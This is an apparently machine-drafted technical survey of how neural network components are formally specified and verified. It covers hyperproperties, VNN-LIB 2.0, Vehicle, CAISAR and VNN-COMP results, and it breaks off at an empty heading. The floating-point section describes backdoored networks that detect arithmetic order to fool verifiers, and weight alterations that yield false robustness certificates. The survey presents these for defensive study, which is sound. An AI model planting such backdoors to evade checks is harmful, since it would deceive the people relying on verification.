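# Formal specification of calibration, stability and recoverability in learned AI components

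## What it means to specify a learned component formally

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do, precise enough for an algorithm to check. Engineers have long written such specifications for circuits, device drivers and critical software, and the field of formal methods studies how to write them and prove that a design meets them. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. People who use such a component in a machine usually want more than accuracy. Its confidence should match how often it is right (calibration), small changes should not disrupt it (stability), and it should return to acceptable behaviour after a failure (recoverability).

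### System, environment, property

Formal verification takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the required property (Φ), in the notation of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017). A verifier determines whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. If it doesn't, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which is an execution in which Φ fails. If it does, some tools also provide a checkable proof.

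A positive verification result is only as reliable as the two models behind it. Engineers traditionally make the environment model E permissive, allowing any behavior within certain constraints. That works for a device driver, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it produces many spurious bug reports, because if other drivers may do anything, some of them will always be able to cause a collision. A tighter E removes these false alarms, but the proof then covers fewer driving situations.

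The standard example in this literature is an automatic emergency braking system. A camera sends images to a neural network, the network outputs whether there is an obstacle ahead and with what confidence, a controller decides how hard to brake, and the car's motion changes what the camera sees next. In 2018 Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the requirement for this system as follows:

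$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow \mathrm{dist}(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\,]$$

This formula requires that, while the autonomous vehicle (AV) is moving, its distance from any object stays above the minimum safe distance Δ. It is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. **G** means "at every moment", and the two $x$ terms are the positions of the vehicle and of an object near it.

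*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) gives a concrete example, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The network that detects the obstacle is a variant of YOLO v11, a fast object detector. The controller estimates the time to collision, computes a warning index, and selects no braking, light braking or maximum braking. If the network misses the obstacle, the car does not brake. The minimum distance to the obstacle is 5 metres.

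The formula deliberately omits the network. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write down a definition that tells dogs from cats would probably not need the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than the component. A system-level specification also helps separate the component's harmless errors from its dangerous ones. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) showed two misclassifications by an image network inside the braking system, only one of which was a hazard.

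This leaves no standard for the network by itself. A team that retrains the network, or buys it from a supplier, can judge it only against requirements on the whole car. Calibration, stability and recoverability are attractive partly because they look like requirements one could impose on the network without defining what a pedestrian is.

### The three properties in the braking system

If a network is calibrated, nine in ten of the video frames that it labels "obstacle" with confidence 0.9 contain an obstacle. A controller that brakes lightly at moderate confidence and hard at high confidence would depend on this calibration.

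A network is stable if two frames that differ only by a little sensor noise get the same output with nearly the same confidence. Control engineers also call the whole loop of camera, controller and car stable if the car's speed and distance settle after a small disturbance. The loop can be unstable even when the network is stable in the first sense.

For recoverability, suppose the network loses the obstacle for half a second in low sun and the car comes closer than Δ. The system recovers if it returns to a permitted state within a stated time. Under the formula above, stopping within that time is enough, because the requirement applies only to a moving car. A car standing half a metre from a pedestrian would therefore count as recovered. Not everyone would choose that definition, so the designer has to decide whether to accept it.

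### Traces and hyperproperties

These properties differ in how much of a system's behaviour one must examine to detect a violation. Computer science defines this difference precisely using traces, where a trace is the record of one execution. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as a sequence of states, infinite by convention, so an execution that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. For a plain network that maps an image to an answer, a trace can simply be one input and its output. A system is then the set $T$ of all its traces.

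A trace property is a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$. Each trace can be checked on its own. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank's credit model that should deny a loan to anyone with no income. A single approved application from someone with no income shows that the model violates this property.

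Another of their rules is that if the model denies someone a loan and that person's income then falls, the model should still deny the loan. Only a pair of applications can violate this rule. Such requirements are hyperproperties, which Clarkson and Schneider define as sets of sets of traces. A hyperproperty $H$ is in effect a set of acceptable systems, and a system with trace set $T$ satisfies it when $T \in H$.

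The income rule is a 2-safety property. A property is $k$-safety if any violation can be demonstrated with at most $k$ finite traces. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a $k$-safety property of a system always reduces to an ordinary single-trace property of $k$ copies of the system running in parallel. A tool that checks only single traces can therefore check the income rule if its user combines two copies of the network into one larger network. Christakis and colleagues give a rule for a moon-landing game that is 20-safety, because checking it involves playing ten games from each of two starting positions.

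Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any $k$. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second. Even after a thousand slow responses, the agreement may still hold, because enough fast responses elsewhere could bring the mean below one second. A cap on the response time within each execution would be easy to check, but it would be a different agreement. Calibration is also a statement about an average over many cases.

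### Safety and liveness

Trace properties divide in another way, according to whether one can ever be certain that a trace has failed. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions still in use. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If a trace $\sigma$ violates it, there is a point $i$ in the trace after which no future can repair the damage:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

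where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. The braking requirement is a safety property. The bad thing is a moving car at distance Δ or less.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as the car coming to rest. Any finite beginning of a trace can be continued so that the whole trace satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The brakes stay on until the car has stopped" combines a safety property (the brakes never release before the car stops) with a liveness property (the car eventually stops).

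Adding a deadline to a liveness property, such as "the car eventually stops", turns it into a safety property. "The car stops within 5 seconds" is a safety property because a car still rolling after 5 seconds has violated it, and nothing the car does later can undo the violation.

Once the car has come too close, the formula with **G** is false of that execution, whatever the car does afterwards. A requirement to recover therefore needs a separate formula that specifies what must happen after the violation.

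### Specifying, proving, testing and monitoring

A specification only defines what counts as failure. The three common ways to investigate whether failures occur all require a specification first.

A proof covers every execution of the model S in the model E, whereas testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with Φ. Christakis and colleagues tested learned models this way. They built Nomos, a language for writing k-safety rules, and a tool that generates inputs to violate those rules. Across models for recidivism, credit, handwritten digits, speech commands, hotel reviews and the landing game, they checked 52 combinations of model and rule and found violations in 33. Each violation is conclusive, but finding none in the other 19 combinations does not prove that the rules hold there.

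A monitor checks an execution as it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned controller operates the system, a monitor checks it against constraints, and a simpler verified controller takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Safety properties suit monitoring well because a violation happens at an identifiable moment. A monitor can never declare a pure liveness property violated, because the required event might still occur. To detect a violation of a 2-safety property, a monitor has to keep earlier executions for comparison.

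### What the 2018 survey covered

The survey by Seshia and colleagues is still a good overview of the properties people try to specify for neural networks. It groups these properties by meaning and classifies each as a trace property or a hyperproperty.

| Class | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | The car keeps its distance | Usually a trace property |
| Input-output robustness | A slightly altered image keeps its label | Trace property at one fixed input; 2-safety over all inputs |
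| Input-output relations | Inputs in one region give outputs in another | Trace property |
| Semantic invariance | Shifting a car within the picture does not change the answer "car" | 2-safety |
| Monotonicity | A higher income never turns a yes into a no | 2-safety |
| Fairness | The chance of a loan does not depend on a sensitive attribute | Probabilistic hyperproperty |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use follow the training distribution | Property of many traces together |
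| Coverage criteria | The tests activate certain neurons | Some of each |
| Temporal specifications | Requirements on a network with memory | Trace property |
| Specifications of learning algorithms | The training code is free of certain errors | Trace property |

An eleventh heading in the survey covers the link between the system's requirement and the component's. Here the survey proposes a "semantic" robustness, which requires similarity between road scenes rather than arrays of pixels.

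Robustness can be specified over single traces or over pairs of traces, depending on whether the reference image is fixed. If it is fixed, its label is already known, so one further trace is enough to show a change. A requirement that covers all images has no reference label known in advance, so showing a violation takes a pair of traces.

The table thus covers stability of predictions well, but it has no separate class for calibration or for recovery from failure. The classes closest to calibration are fairness and the distributional assumptions, which also concern frequencies over a population. Recovery would have to go under system-level or temporal specifications. Seshia's 2021 version of the classification adds a distinction between yes-or-no and quantitative properties, and it lists stability, safety and liveness for whole systems, but it still omits calibration.

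I would not read too much into a gap in a taxonomy, and neither absence shows that the property is impossible to formalise.

 

The focus on local robustness, meaning robustness around one given input, is partly habit. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research on verifying learned models has largely stayed with this property, and the common file format for verifier queries developed around it. Interest in calibration has come from engineering, where Zheng and colleagues include calibration requirements among the properties that a contract for a learned component should state.

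### Four questions to ask of a property

The claim that someone has "formalised" a property can mean several things, and four questions pull them apart.

Robustness can be specified formally. Bollig gives a formula for it that uses only linear inequalities, logical connectives, quantifiers and a symbol for the network's input-output relation. Nobody has such a formula for "the network recognises pedestrians".

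A specification can be checked only if its terms refer to something measurable. The braking formula contains a distance. A simulator provides the true distance at every step, but a car on the road has only its sensors. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out that the requirement entails a set of sensors that the vehicle must use to check it. If the only sensor is the camera that feeds the network, the check repeats the network's mistakes, because an obstacle that the network misses has no measured distance.

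Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every formula of the kind just described for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof rewrites the network as a formula of linear arithmetic, for which a decision procedure exists. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, even whether the network accepts any input sequence is undecidable in general. A decidable property can still be impractical to check. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) classifies complete checking of the most popular kinds of network and property as NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm can need exponential time in the worst case. It describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

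Specifications of a learned component differ in the data needed to support them. A proof that covers every image within some distance of a given one needs no data beyond that image. The claim that nine in ten of the frames at confidence 0.9 contain an obstacle depends on the input distribution, the probabilities with which images and their true labels occur in use. Inspecting the network's weights cannot determine those probabilities, so evidence for the claim has to come from samples. Samples from last summer's roads are evidence about this winter's only if the two are alike in the relevant ways.

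## Specification languages for neural networks

To check a property of a network automatically, an engineer has to write the property in a language that a verifier can read. Most verifiers use the same language, VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which uses one file for the network and another for the property. The network is stored in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property is written in a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers.

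Their example is a network for adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's own speed $x_0$, the relative speed of the car in front $x_1$ and the distance between them $x_2$, and its output is an acceleration $y_0$. The property file contains these bounds and little else:

$$0 \le x_0 \le 50,\quad -50 \le x_1 \le 50,\quad 0 \le x_2 \le 150,\quad -3 \le y_0 \le 1$$

The intended meaning is that whenever the inputs lie in the first three ranges, the acceleration lies in the fourth.

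### The faults of version 1.0

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of VNN-LIB. It has no formal syntax, can describe only one network with one input and one output, and has no numeric types. It also has no formal semantics, meaning no rule that turns a file into an exact mathematical question.

Because VNN-LIB had no fixed syntax, solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. The lack of a semantics is a worse problem, as the cruise-control file shows. Demarchi and colleagues treat the bound on $y_0$ as the requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes VNN-LIB as a language of satisfaction queries, in which the solver looks for an input that makes every constraint true. On that reading, the solver only has to find one input with an acceptable acceleration,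 which would almost always exist whether or not the network is safe. To check the requirement, the engineer must negate the bound on $y_0$ by hand.

Because a specification could refer to only one network, users merged several ONNX files into one before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product, and that the solver cannot reuse results it derives about one copy of a network when it analyses another copy. VNN-LIB files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness requirement for small images that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

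### A query in version 2.0

Daggitt (2025) announced the new standard in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and the paper by Roy and colleagues sets out its theory. A query now has a version line, a list of network declarations and a list of assertions. The query below omits the version line. It checks the income rule for the bank's credit model, which says that a lower income never turns a refusal into an approval. The model takes an income and a debt, and a positive output means the loan is approved.

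```
(declare-network before
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network after
  (equal-to before)
  (declare-input  U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<  U[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== U[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (>  V[0,0] 0.0))
```

The semantics of version 2.0 turns every query into one question: does an input exist that satisfies all the assertions? If $f$ is the credit model, $x$ the original application and $u$ the later one, this query means

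$$\exists x, u:\; f(x) \le 0 \;\wedge\; u_0 < x_0 \;\wedge\; u_1 = x_1 \;\wedge\; f(u) > 0$$

The income rule is a claim about all pairs of applications:

$$\forall x, u:\; \big(f(x) \le 0 \;\wedge\; u_0 < x_0 \;\wedge\; u_1 = x_1\big) \Rightarrow f(u) \le 0$$

The first formula is the negation of the second. A "for all" claim is false exactly when a counterexample exists, so the engineer describes a counterexample and hopes the solver finds none. If the solver returns values for X and U, they are two applications on which the model breaks the rule. If it proves that no such values exist, the rule holds for every pair, including absurd ones with negative incomes, unless further assertions exclude them.

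The line `(equal-to before)` declares that both networks are the same model file. This expresses the two-copy construction for 2-safety properties, so the user no longer has to build the larger network. The alternative, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A team could use it to require that retraining never changes an output by more than 0.1 within some region of inputs. Both declarations let a solver reuse its deductions from one network on the other. A third addition, `declare-hidden`, names a value computed inside the network, so that assertions can constrain internal features as well as inputs and outputs.

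### Network theories

A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate ONNX file, so the query's meaning depends on the file's. The ONNX format keeps changing and has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote ONNX's entire description of what the convolution operator computes, a single sentence saying that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

Roy and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call a network theory, a list of what any model format must supply before VNN-LIB can refer to it: the number types and their values, the models, the function each model computes, a test for when two models are isomorphic, and the meaning of operations such as addition and comparison. They define VNN-LIB once in terms of that list, so each version of ONNX needs its own network theory but the language stays the same.

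This solution is tidy, but the network theory for ONNX still has to be written. A working group began work on the semantics of a safety-related subset in 2024 and, according to Roy and colleagues, had announced no release date by 2026.

The syntax, type rules and semantics of version 2.0 of the standard have been formalised in Agda, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks definitions and proofs written in it. The formalisation rules out inconsistencies within the standard and gives tool builders a definition against which they can prove their solvers correct, but it does not verify any existing solver.

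A verifier does not have to handle every query. It may, for example, accept only queries about single networks. Version 2.0 includes a command for verifiers to report what they support, and the VNN-LIB project collects these reports in a searchable database. Roy and colleagues planned version 2.0 benchmarks for the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

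Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that the order of operations can then change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ evaluates to 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{53}+1$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ evaluates to 1. A graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel may use a different order on each run, and an ONNX file does not specify the order.

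A verifier can correctly bound a network's exact, real-valued output and still be wrong about what the network outputs when it runs. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with a backdoor that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Those networks were deliberately sabotaged, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters for ordinary networks. It uses a robustness certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier passes an image if the winning class leads by more than the outputs can change within a stated distance of that image. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates,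 where the network running in 32-bit floating point gave a different answer for a nearby image. These occurred at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter. At the standard distances, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%,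 were false.

The gap therefore looks mostly harmless at these sizes if a team trained the network itself, but it is a security hole if the network comes from an untrusted supplier, and the real-number certificate does not reveal it. The gap can be closed for at least some networks. Murray built a certifier that accounts for the rounding, checked its theory in the proof assistant Rocq, and ran it on fully connected networks, taking milliseconds per input.

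In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the user must choose whether a solver may ignore rounding. The credit query above declares its numbers as `float32`, so a solver that reasons about real numbers does not answer it soundly. A user who accepts real-number reasoning must give every variable the special type `real`. Roy and colleagues treat this as explicit permission to ignore rounding and an acknowledgement that the answer may therefore be wrong. They included this option because they did not want to declare the many existing real-number solvers non-compliant.

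Declaring `float32` solves only part of the problem. The semantics of version 2.0 assigns each model a single function, but the order of operations in a deployed network can vary, so Szász and colleagues describe the network by the set of all outputs it might produce on a given input. A proof about the single function covers the deployed network only if the hardware computes that function.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

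The numbers in a query are the network's inputs, which engineers usually rescale from the quantities they care about. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof about the rescaled numbers to a proof about the system. They developed Vehicle, a language and compiler, to bridge this gap.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A small network receives the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous one $p$, both in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, by induction over time steps, that it never does if the network $f$ satisfies

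$$|x| \le 3.25 \;\wedge\; |p| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x,p) + 2x - p| < 1.25$$

A specialist in vehicle control can read and dispute that requirement. The network, however, expects each reading on a scale from 0 to 1, obtained by adding 4 and dividing by 8. Vehicle takes the requirement and the scaling rule together and works out the queries for the solver. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the scaled readings and $y_0$ is the output, then $2x - p$ becomes $16x_0 - 8x_1 - 4$. The sum can break its limit from above or from below, so there are two queries, and neither may have a solution:

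$$0.09375 \le x_0, x_1 \le 0.90625 \;\wedge\; y_0 + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25$$

$$0.09375 \le x_0, x_1 \le 0.90625 \;\wedge\; y_0 + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75$$

The number 5.25 has no obvious connection to a road, and an engineer who made a mistake in this algebra would get a valid proof of the wrong property. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation into queries is sound.

If the solver finds no solution to either query, Vehicle exports the result to Agda, where it supplies the missing premise of the proof about the car. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, so Agda rejects the proof if someone retrains the network. Agda relies on Vehicle's report that the solver succeeded and does not check this independently. The compiler can also turn the same specification into a training objective, which steers the network towards the property but does not guarantee it.

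Vehicle makes specifications easier to write and harder to get wrong, but it does not extend what the underlying solver, Marabou, can check. Vehicle rejects non-linear constraints and assumes that networks compute with real numbers.

### CAISAR and DNNP

*The CAISAR Platform* describes a tool, CAISAR, that addresses the scaling problem by building the specification's arithmetic into the network. Users write specifications in WhyML, an established language for verifying ordinary programs, and can refer to several networks and to whole datasets. CAISAR translates the arithmetic into extra ONNX operations, attaches them to the network and sends a simple query about the enlarged network to an existing verifier.

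CAISAR's developers wrote ten standard properties in physical units for ACAS Xu, a long-used benchmark set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and compared the results with those for the usual rescaled versions. The verifier PyRAT had proved six of the ten in rescaled form. With the conversion built into the network, it proved two of those six and ran out of time on the other four. Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three properties that have none, and to a rescaled property that Marabou itself had proved. Such disagreements, which CAISAR can expose by sending one specification to several tools, are a reason not to rely on a single solver's answer.

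Verifiers may not be able to check a property even if CAISAR can express it. One example requires two networks to give nearly equal outputs on all valid inputs, and every verifier the developers tried timed out.

DNNP is older and simpler. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) embeds it in Python, so a specification can load its test images with the same code that prepared the training data. The DNNV tool translates DNNP properties for 13 verifiers and can rewrite a property that a verifier doesn't accept. For example, a property might require that whenever a network labels a picture "coat", its score for "pullover" is at least its score for "sneaker". DNNV adds layers that sort the network's outputs into violations and non-violations, so a verifier that handles only robustness can check the property. Of 223 possible pairings of verifier and benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with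 it. DNNP's published grammar includes a "for all", although Cordeiro and colleagues describe the language as lacking quantifiers.

### What version 2.0 cannot express

An assertion in VNN-LIB 2.0 joins comparisons with "and" and "or". Each comparison relates two arithmetic expressions, and every variable is an input, output or internal value of a declared network. The grammar has no term for a probability, an average or an input distribution.

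VNN-LIB queries cannot express calibration, because no network variable represents the input distribution. A query can require a braking network's confidence to stay above 0.9 throughout a region of inputs, since confidence is one of the network's outputs, but it cannot require nine in ten of the frames at that confidence to contain an obstacle. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field would benefit from a probabilistic specification language, and logics with probability operators exist outside VNN-LIB.

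Specification languages for neural networks can express more of what stability requires than of what calibration requires. A robustness query treats every input in a region equally, so a single counterexample refutes it, even a pattern of pixels that no camera would ever produce. These languages cannot express a requirement such as "the answer stays the same for 99.9% of the noise this sensor produces". The common substitute is to check small regions around known images, hoping that real inputs fall inside them. For recoverability, the languages cannot express a requirement on the probability of recovering from a random fault.

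Unlike signal temporal logic, the grammar has no way to express time, which makes recoverability the hardest of the three properties to specify. A user can imitate a fixed deadline by declaring one copy of the network per time step and adding assertions that link each copy's inputs to the previous copy's outputs. For a controller that acts ten times a second, a five-second deadline takes fifty copies. Quantities outside the network, such as the wind, have no variables of their own, so the user must eliminate them by algebra or add them to the model as dummy inputs. For the braking camera, the user can't write the linking assertions because nobody has a formula for the next image. The method also can't express "the car eventually recovers", because without a deadline no fixed number of copies is enough.

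Specifying that a control loop settles after a disturbance presents the same difficulty, though the crosswind example suggests a way around it. In that example, the proof assistant handled time by induction, so the solver had to check only a condition on a single step. A calibration requirement involves time only if the calibration must last, say, from one season to the next.

Version 2.0 also cannot alternate quantifiers, as in "for every $x$ there exists a $y$". A query states that an input with some property exists, and its negation states that all inputs lack that property, but no query can combine the two forms. Vehicle reports an error for specifications that alternate quantifiers, and CAISAR does not directly support them. The textbook definition of continuity has this form because it requires, for every output tolerance, an input distance that keeps the output within that tolerance.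 A query can therefore express stability for a fixed tolerance and distance, but not for all tolerances at once. The restriction matters little for calibration, which is difficult to specify because it involves probabilities.

The loss is more serious for recoverability. A natural requirement is that from every state the fault can cause, some sequence of braking commands brings the car back to safety, and this alternates universal and existential quantifiers. An engineer can avoid the alternation by asking whether one particular backup controller always succeeds, but a failure then shows only that this controller is inadequate, since another might have saved the car. Bollig's decision procedure covers formulas with alternating quantifiers for ReLU networks over the real numbers, so undecidability is not the obstacle, at least in that setting.

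## Stability of predictions when inputs change

The simplest stability requirement concerns a single known input. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at the input $x$, for the distance $\epsilon$, if

$$\forall x':\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x')) = \mathrm{class}(f(x))$$

where $\mathrm{class}$ picks the label with the highest score. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value. The permitted inputs $x'$ then form a box around $x$, which is one kind of norm ball. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, every value in an ordinary 8-bit image may move up or down by one step of brightness.

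The formula does not require the label to be correct. A braking network that mislabels a pedestrian as a shadow in one image and in every nearby image is still locally robust at that image. The formula also does not limit how much the confidence may change, although the controller uses it to set the braking force. To limit that change, an engineer has to add a separate bound, such as a maximum drop in confidence of 0.05.

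The margin is the score of the current label minus the highest score of any other label. If the margin stays above zero throughout the ball, the label cannot change, so verifiers check local robustness by proving that the minimum margin over the ball is positive.

### Bounds and splits

Consider a network small enough to check by hand, with the margin

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.1$$

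for $x$ from −1 to 1. The margin is 0.1 up to $x = 0$, climbs to 0.6 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Its true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is robust.

Nobody can draw this graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers compute bounds instead. The crudest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the margin stays positive, because it combines the value of ReLU(x) at $x = 0$ with the value of ReLU(x − 0.5) at $x = 1$, although both neurons always receive the same $x$.

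Branch and bound cuts the input range into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Splitting at 0 and 0.5 gives:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

The margin is therefore at least 0.1 everywhere, which completes the proof. The bound between 0.5 and 1 is still loose, since the actual margin there is 0.6, but a positive bound is enough. When a piece has a negative bound, the verifier searches it for a real counterexample and splits it again if it finds none.

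The strongest verifiers replace the ranges with straight lines, which keep track of the shared $x$. Over the whole range, ReLU(x) is at least $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most $0.25(x+1)$. Together these give

$$f(x) \ge (\alpha - 0.25)\,x - 0.15$$

The best choice is $\alpha = 0.25$, which raises the bound from −0.4 to −0.15 without splitting. After one split at 0, the same method proves the margin's minimum of 0.1. On the right half, ReLU(x) equals $x$ and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most $0.5x$, so the margin is at least $0.5x + 0.1$. Interval bounds still give −0.4 on that half. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent and runs these calculations on a graphics processor.

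Splitting the input range works when there are few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating each ReLU's on and off states as separate cases. With $n$ undecided neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, which fits the exponential worst case described earlier. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

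However, verification can be much faster in practice than in the worst case. Each collision-avoidance network in the ACAS Xu benchmark has 300 neurons and so up to $2^{300}$ cases, but the original verification runs took from seconds to days. By 2025, three tools could each solve all 186 of the benchmark's queries within 116 seconds per query.

### What verifiers can settle

Those ACAS Xu figures come from VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. A tool settles a query by proving the property or by producing a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the following year's results.

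| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Regular and extended benchmarks | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Largest network | 138 million parameters | 138 million parameters |
| Queries in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Settled by the runner-up | 2,437 (90%), NeuralSAT | 3,108 (92%), Vibecheck |

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is itself largely the work of an AI. Its developers built it with Claude Code over two months.

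The 95% figure depends on which queries were included, so I would not read it as the chance that a verifier can handle a given network. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 regular queries concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about the 138-million-parameter image network VGG-16, some of which allowed only one pixel to change, but it settled only 125 of 200 about two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each. The transformer queries had been filtered to remove easy ones.

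SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds once, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole gap.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks trained to be provably robust. A network for CIFAR-10 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% at $\epsilon = 2/255$. For a network trained for $\epsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Widening the first network did not help verification, and 14% of queries on the wider version were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

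### Wrong answers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Anyone can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if someone finds a real counterexample. Any count of false proofs may therefore be too low.

SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark, hides a counterexample in every query, so every claimed proof is wrong. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA claimed 12 and 18 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. The organisers of that year's competition scored it twice, because some counterexamples broke the property on one machine and narrowly failed to break it on another. The strict scoring, with no numerical tolerance, awarded points for the 30 false proofs, while the scoring with a tolerance of one in a million penalised them.

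Under the tolerant scoring, α,β-CROWN and nnenum gave no wrong answers in the regular track. PyRAT gave 2, NeuralSAT 17, NNV 19, CORA 20 and SobolBox 437. SobolBox infers its "proofs" from samples, and its developer describes them as unsound. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its errors. NNV reported 190 of 200 queries about CIFAR-100 networks as proved, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200.

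In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly and allowed a small tolerance only on the outputs. They counted 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT, 955 for Agate, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include missing counterexamples. Agate is a new tool and had a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A tool's clean record in one year evidently does not guarantee a clean record for its next version. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

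### Randomised smoothing

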